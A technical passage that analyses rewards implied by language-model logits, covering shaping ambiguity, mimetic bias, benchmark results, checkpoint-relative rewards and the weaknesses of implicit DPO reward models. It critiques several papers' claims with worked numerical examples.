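r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When we add up the rewards for a whole response, the intermediate state values cancel, as shaping terms do, and the value after the last token is zero. The total is therefore

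α log π(y|x) + V(x)

The second term depends only on the prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the implied reward always ranks the more probable response higher.

To see this in numbers, let a model answer a question about Australia's capital. It first gives "Canberra" a logit of 2 and "Sydney" a logit of 0. After either city, it gives ending the response a logit of 1 and adding "probably" a logit of 0. All other tokens have negligible probability, and the temperature is 1. The last column of the table shows the rewards after we add 5 to all logits in the state that follows "Canberra":

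| Token | Log-probability | Implied reward | Implied reward after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | −0.127 | 0.687 | −4.313 |
| End of response | −0.313 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | −0.440 | 1.687 | 1.687 |

The total is the log-likelihood, −0.440, plus V(x) = 2.127. The response "Sydney" has a log-likelihood of −2.440, so its total is −0.313. The shift leaves both totals unchanged but moves 5 units of reward from one token to another. An analyst can therefore compare complete responses without knowing the per-state shift, but cannot use these rewards to assign credit to individual tokens. Nor can the analyst compare totals between prompts, because a shift at the prompt raises the total for all its responses.

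If the writers are Boltzmann experts and the model matches their probabilities, the difference in total implied reward between two responses to a prompt equals the difference in true reward. Li, Xu and colleagues use this to bound the error in predicting people's preferences, assuming that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in true reward. If every log-probability is within ε of the writers' own, the predicted probability of a preference is wrong by at most αHε/2 for responses of H tokens. At α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.25 for 50 tokens and 1 for 200 tokens, where it is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

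### When a probable response is a good one

Whether the reward is useful depends on how writers choose their words. If they were all Boltzmann experts with the same goal, a response twice as probable as another would be better by α log 2. But writers have different goals and different knowledge, so a model that predicts their text accurately will give common mistakes a high reward.

A good response can also be improbable because there are many ways to word it. Suppose 90% of replies to a question are correct but divide evenly among 1,000 phrasings, while the other 10% all use the same wrong sentence. Each correct phrasing has a probability of 0.0009, and the wrong sentence has a probability of 0.1. At temperature 1, the implied reward is therefore 4.7 higher for the wrong sentence than for any correct one. Replies would follow this pattern if writers first decided what to say and then how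 to say it. The Boltzmann model treats every complete text as a separate option, so under that model the wrong sentence's high probability implies high quality.

A prompt can help by changing which kind of writer the model imitates. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on preference data from four professional domains: academia, business, literature and art, and entertainment. They gave the same model a different instruction for each domain and compared the endogenous rewards of two responses. Each instruction predicted preferences best in its own domain, with accuracies between 63% and 77%. With the entertainment instruction, the response preferred in academia had the higher reward only 30% of the time, well below chance.

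The implied reward depends on the prompt. This is useful for someone who wants to adjust the reward with words, though they have to know what to ask for. It also means that a set of weights has no single implied reward that could count as the model's view of what is good.

*LC-ERD* calls the underlying problem mimetic bias, in which a reward favours statistically likely text over logically sound text. Li, Xu and colleagues warn that training on the endogenous reward could amplify the original model's biases and reward false or harmful statements that fit its learned patterns.

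### Benchmarks for the endogenous reward

RM-Bench tests reward models, which score responses, by checking whether they score the better of two responses higher. Li, Xu and colleagues computed the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared it with reward models trained on preference data and with a method that asks the same Qwen model whether a response is good. These are the percentages of correct choices:

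| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, trained | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward, trained | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Asking the model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward needed no additional training and did as well on average as the trained models. Its lead of 0.1 points is too small to matter, especially since its four subject scores average 71.5, not the reported 70.2. Its advantage comes from chat. In maths and code, where a response can read well and still be wrong, it was only slightly better than chance and worse than the best trained models. On the hard pairs, it was no better than chance.

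The theory concerns models trained only by next-token prediction, but the experiment tests instruction-following models, which developers usually train on preferences as well. Some of the reward's accuracy could therefore come from the preference labels used in that training.

Li, Xu and colleagues also gave later tokens less weight, so the scores were not plain log-likelihoods. They multiplied the weight by 0.93 at each token until it reached a minimum of 0.03, at about the 50th token. In their other experiments, the factor was 0.95 with no minimum, so the first 50 tokens of a long response have 92% of the total weight.

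With these weights, the state values no longer cancel, so the per-state shift affects the scores. With a factor of 0.95, the response "Canberra" in the example scores 1.637 before the shift and 1.387 after it. Over a long response, a shift of 5 in every state after the first token lowers the score by almost 5. Two models with identical probabilities could therefore rank the same responses differently.

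On Multifaceted-Bench, which contains many different user preferences, the endogenous reward was right 59.3% of the time. The same model was right 56.9% of the time when asked to compare the two responses directly.

### Training on the endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning with this reward reduces a clone's compounding errors. They assume that the writers are Boltzmann experts and that the true reward for each token is between 0 and 1. Their upper bound on the loss in true reward grows as H²ε for the clone and as Hε for the model trained by reinforcement learning, so doubling the response length H quadruples the first bound and doubles the second.

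The theorem drops the entropy bonus during reinforcement learning, although it assumes that the writers had one. The circularity argument therefore doesn't apply, because it concerns optimising the soft implied reward at the same temperature, which returns the clone. Without the bonus, the optimal policy always gives the clone's most probable complete response. If the clone matches Boltzmann experts exactly, this is also the best response under the true reward. The improvement over the clone comes from the lower temperature, as at the fork.

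If we count the bonus as part of the value, the clone's loss also has a bound linear in H. The loss is then α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the clone's responses from the experts' responses, and it is at most αHε. The change from H² to H is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning has repaired the clone's errors. The theorem also compares two upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss.

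The guarantee is further limited because ε is the largest error in any log-probability, over every text and every token, including those that never occur in the data. If writers use a token once in a million times and the model predicts it once in 10,000, ε is at least 4.6. For 500 tokens and α = 1, the full linear bound of 2αHε is then about 4,600, although the loss cannot exceed 500. Cross-entropy training does little to correct such rare errors, but an agent that maximises log-likelihood may select responses whose probability the model has overestimated.

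Li, Xu and colleagues use the circularity argument themselves to explain why a second round of training would not help. The trained policy is already optimal for the reward, so extracting a new reward from it and training on that reward would return the same policy. The argument does not apply to the first round, but only because that round removes the entropy bonus.

They tested the first round on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the original model to compute the reward and training it on mathematics problems. The trained model did better on all five benchmarks:

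| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

One example suggests how training changed the model. The task was to find the smallest positive a for which all roots of x³ + ax² + ax + 1 are real. The original model derived a correct condition on a, then wrote a Python program and invented an output of 0, although the correct answer is 3. After training, the model gave a short, clear solution.

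This fits the view that training concentrates probability on responses that were already likely under the original model. With the undiscounted reward at α = 1 and the experiment's penalty of 0.01 for departing from the original model, the optimal policy would raise the original response probabilities to the power of 101 and rescale them. The actual reward was discounted, so this only roughly describes the experiment. The results compare the trained model only with the original at the same sampling temperature. Comparing it with the original sampled at a lower temperature, or with a direct search for the original's most probable response, would show how much of the gain requires reinforcement learning.

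### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Li, Vu and colleagues begin with IQ-Learn's objective, set γ to 1 and remove the additional penalty on rewards. For one expert response with states s₀ to s_H, the objective at temperature 1 is

Σ_t [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

where t runs from 0 to H − 1, and V(s_H) is zero because the response has ended. Pairing each state value with the Q-value of the same state turns the objective into the log-likelihood:

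Σ_t [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)] = Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t)

Maximising it is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning. This is the undiscounted form of the earlier reduction of IQ-Learn to behavioural cloning. A per-state shift again leaves the objective unchanged, so the equivalence redescribes fine-tuning but adds no information about the writers' reward.

Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most 1/μ times the error in how often the policy visits each state and action. This theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and μ measures the penalty's curvature. The equivalence with fine-tuning requires no such penalty, so the theorem doesn't cover the reward extracted from a fine-tuned model. The proof also assumes that the penalty's gradient is zero at the true reward. For a penalty on squared rewards, this holds only if the true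 reward is zero everywhere.

Cundy and Ermon's SequenceMatch (2023) had already applied imitation learning to language models. Unlike ordinary cloning, it compares the sequences a model generates with those in the data, so training also covers texts that the model reaches through its own mistakes. It also adds a backspace action, which lets the model delete a token that has made the text unlike the training data.

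### A reward relative to an earlier checkpoint

Using log-probabilities directly as a reward creates a length bias. Every log-probability is zero or negative, so an additional token can never raise the total. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token response totals −4.5 and a 200-token response totals −44.6. An agent that maximises this reward therefore has an incentive to stop early. Including the state values does not change this incentive, because it adds the same V(x) to every response's total.

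Li, Vu and colleagues counter the bias by using the reward

r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π_ref is a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token has a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. A longer response can therefore earn more than a shorter one.

This subtraction changes which responses are best, so it is not potential-based shaping. The total reward becomes the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability rose. A response whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million gets a reward of 6.9, while one that rose from 10% to 50% gets 1.6. Training samples from the current policy, which starts as the fine-tuned model, so it will rarely encounter the first response early on. Still, the optimal policy for this reward differs from the optimal policy for the reward implied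 by the logits.

Li, Vu and colleagues' algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, samples responses to the fine-tuning prompts. For each token, it sums the rewards from that token through the end of the response, then changes the token's probability in proportion to the sum. A hand-made example shows how token-level rewards might help. In a solution about overtime pay, the researchers changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens changed little.

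They tested the method on four pre-trained models with 100,000 prompts and responses from the Open-Orca data set. GPT-4o, a model by OpenAI, compared each response with one from the fine-tuned model, so 50% means no improvement. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions:

| Model | Relative to checkpoint | Value term kept | No checkpoint baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
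| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.0% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0% | 53.9% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 63.5% | 50.6% |

On two other sets of prompts, the full method won between 55% and 67% of comparisons. It scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10. The method used the same demonstrations and prompts as fine-tuning, so the gains did not come from new examples.

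The results support subtracting the checkpoint more than they support using the implied reward. The log-probability reward alone gave little or no improvement and often made the model worse. Length bias is a plausible reason, but judge models can also favour longer responses. Comparing responses of similar length would help separate an improvement in quality from the judge's bias towards longer responses.

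The middle column is harder to explain. Its reward is described as log π_SFT(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′), with no checkpoint. Li, Vu and colleagues prove that this reward and log π_SFT(a|s) give the same expected gradient, since the sums of future rewards differ only by the value of the current state. Yet the win rates in the last two columns differ by 8 to 13 points, which the theory does not explain. Possible causes are noise in the gradient estimates, clipping and other adjustments in the training software, or a checkpoint baseline left in the middle variant.

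Rewarding each token can make learning less noisy than giving the same total reward at the end, but it adds no information about which tokens matter. The state contains all earlier tokens, so their total reward is a constant for that state and doesn't affect the expected gradient. The claim that token rewards assign credit better therefore needs similar caution, even though they had higher AlpacaEval win rates than a single reward at the end on both LLaMA-3.1-8B (60.6% vs. 57.9%) and Mistral (61.0% vs. 46.6%).

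Performance was best without discounting and with a checkpoint from about the middle of fine-tuning. An early checkpoint gave large, variable rewards, while a late one was so similar to the final model that the rewards were small. Li, Xu and colleagues, who used a different reward, applied a discount factor of 0.95 in their mathematics training.

### Why wording matters to implicit reward models

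DPO's reward is also a log-probability relative to a reference model, and researchers have tested more thoroughly how well it scores responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares this implicit reward with a conventional reward model, training both from the same language model with the same preference pairs and loss function. The conventional model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response, while the implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

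In a controlled test, a conventional reward model and an implicit one were trained on four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, with agreement marked as better. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the conventional model was still perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time. The implicit model had learned to prefer particular words, which lowered the reward it gave to other words with the same meaning.

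A single softmax over four one-word responses shows part of the mechanism: "Yes" and "No", with probability 0.3 each, and "Sure" and "Nope", with probability 0.2 each. Training raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall from 0.2 to 0.151, so the model has learned nothing about which of them is better. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-token responses and fixed internal representations, training never changes the difference in reward between two unseen tokens, so the implicit reward model's accuracy on them stays at 50%. A conventional reward model can do better if the representations place words with similar meanings close together.

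They also tested another explanation, that an implicit reward model does worse because it must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained an implicit and a conventional reward model to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the conventional one, but could not generate any, so a model can rank responses well without being able to produce good ones.

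With real preference data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit versions were generally less accurate than the conventional ones on paraphrases and translations. They also did worse on ordinary test responses after training on general chat. When the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code, they did as well or better.

These experiments tested models trained on preference pairs, not models trained only by likelihood, so we can't apply the 2% result to the endogenous reward. A pre-trained model was trained on many ways to express the same idea, while the controlled test used only eight responses. But cross-entropy also raises the probability of the exact token in the data at the expense of alternatives. Even if the model estimates every probability perfectly, there is still the problem that a correct answer's probability is divided among many phrasings.

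### The claim that logits are identical to soft action values

*LC-ERD* states the language-model argument most strongly. In an appendix, it compares the cross-entropy objective with an inverse reinforcement learning objective, notes that they have the same maximisers, and concludes that the logits are the soft action values. But adding a state-dependent constant to the logits changes neither objective, so the shared maximisers include every version of the logits shifted in this way.

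Softmax normalisation over the vocabulary removes the shift from the probabilities, so it leaves the shaping term ambiguous. The second argument in the appendix, that normalisation fixes this term and makes the reward unique, is therefore mistaken.

The structure of a language model gives a direct counterexample. The logit of a token is the dot product of a vector for that token and a vector h(s) that represents the text. If we add the same vector w to all token vectors in this final layer, every logit in state s changes by w·h(s). All probabilities and the training loss stay the same, provided the model does not also use these token vectors to read its input. Without discounting, the implied reward changes by w·h(s) − w·h(s′), where s′ is the next state.

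The mistake affects the claim more than the algorithm. *LC-ERD* adds a shaping term to the implied reward, and this term cancels V for both the current and next states. The remaining reward is α log π(a|s) plus a term based on how far the current policy is from a consensus among sampled solutions, and neither part depends on the per-state shift.

*LC-ERD*, from another group, also tests the endogenous reward, as a baseline for its own method. On Qwen2.5-72B, training with the endogenous reward raised the success rate on the MATH benchmark from 46.2% to 53.9%. The full *LC-ERD* method reached 65.2%, but it also keeps only sampled solutions whose final answers pass a check, which adds information about correctness that the original logits do not contain.
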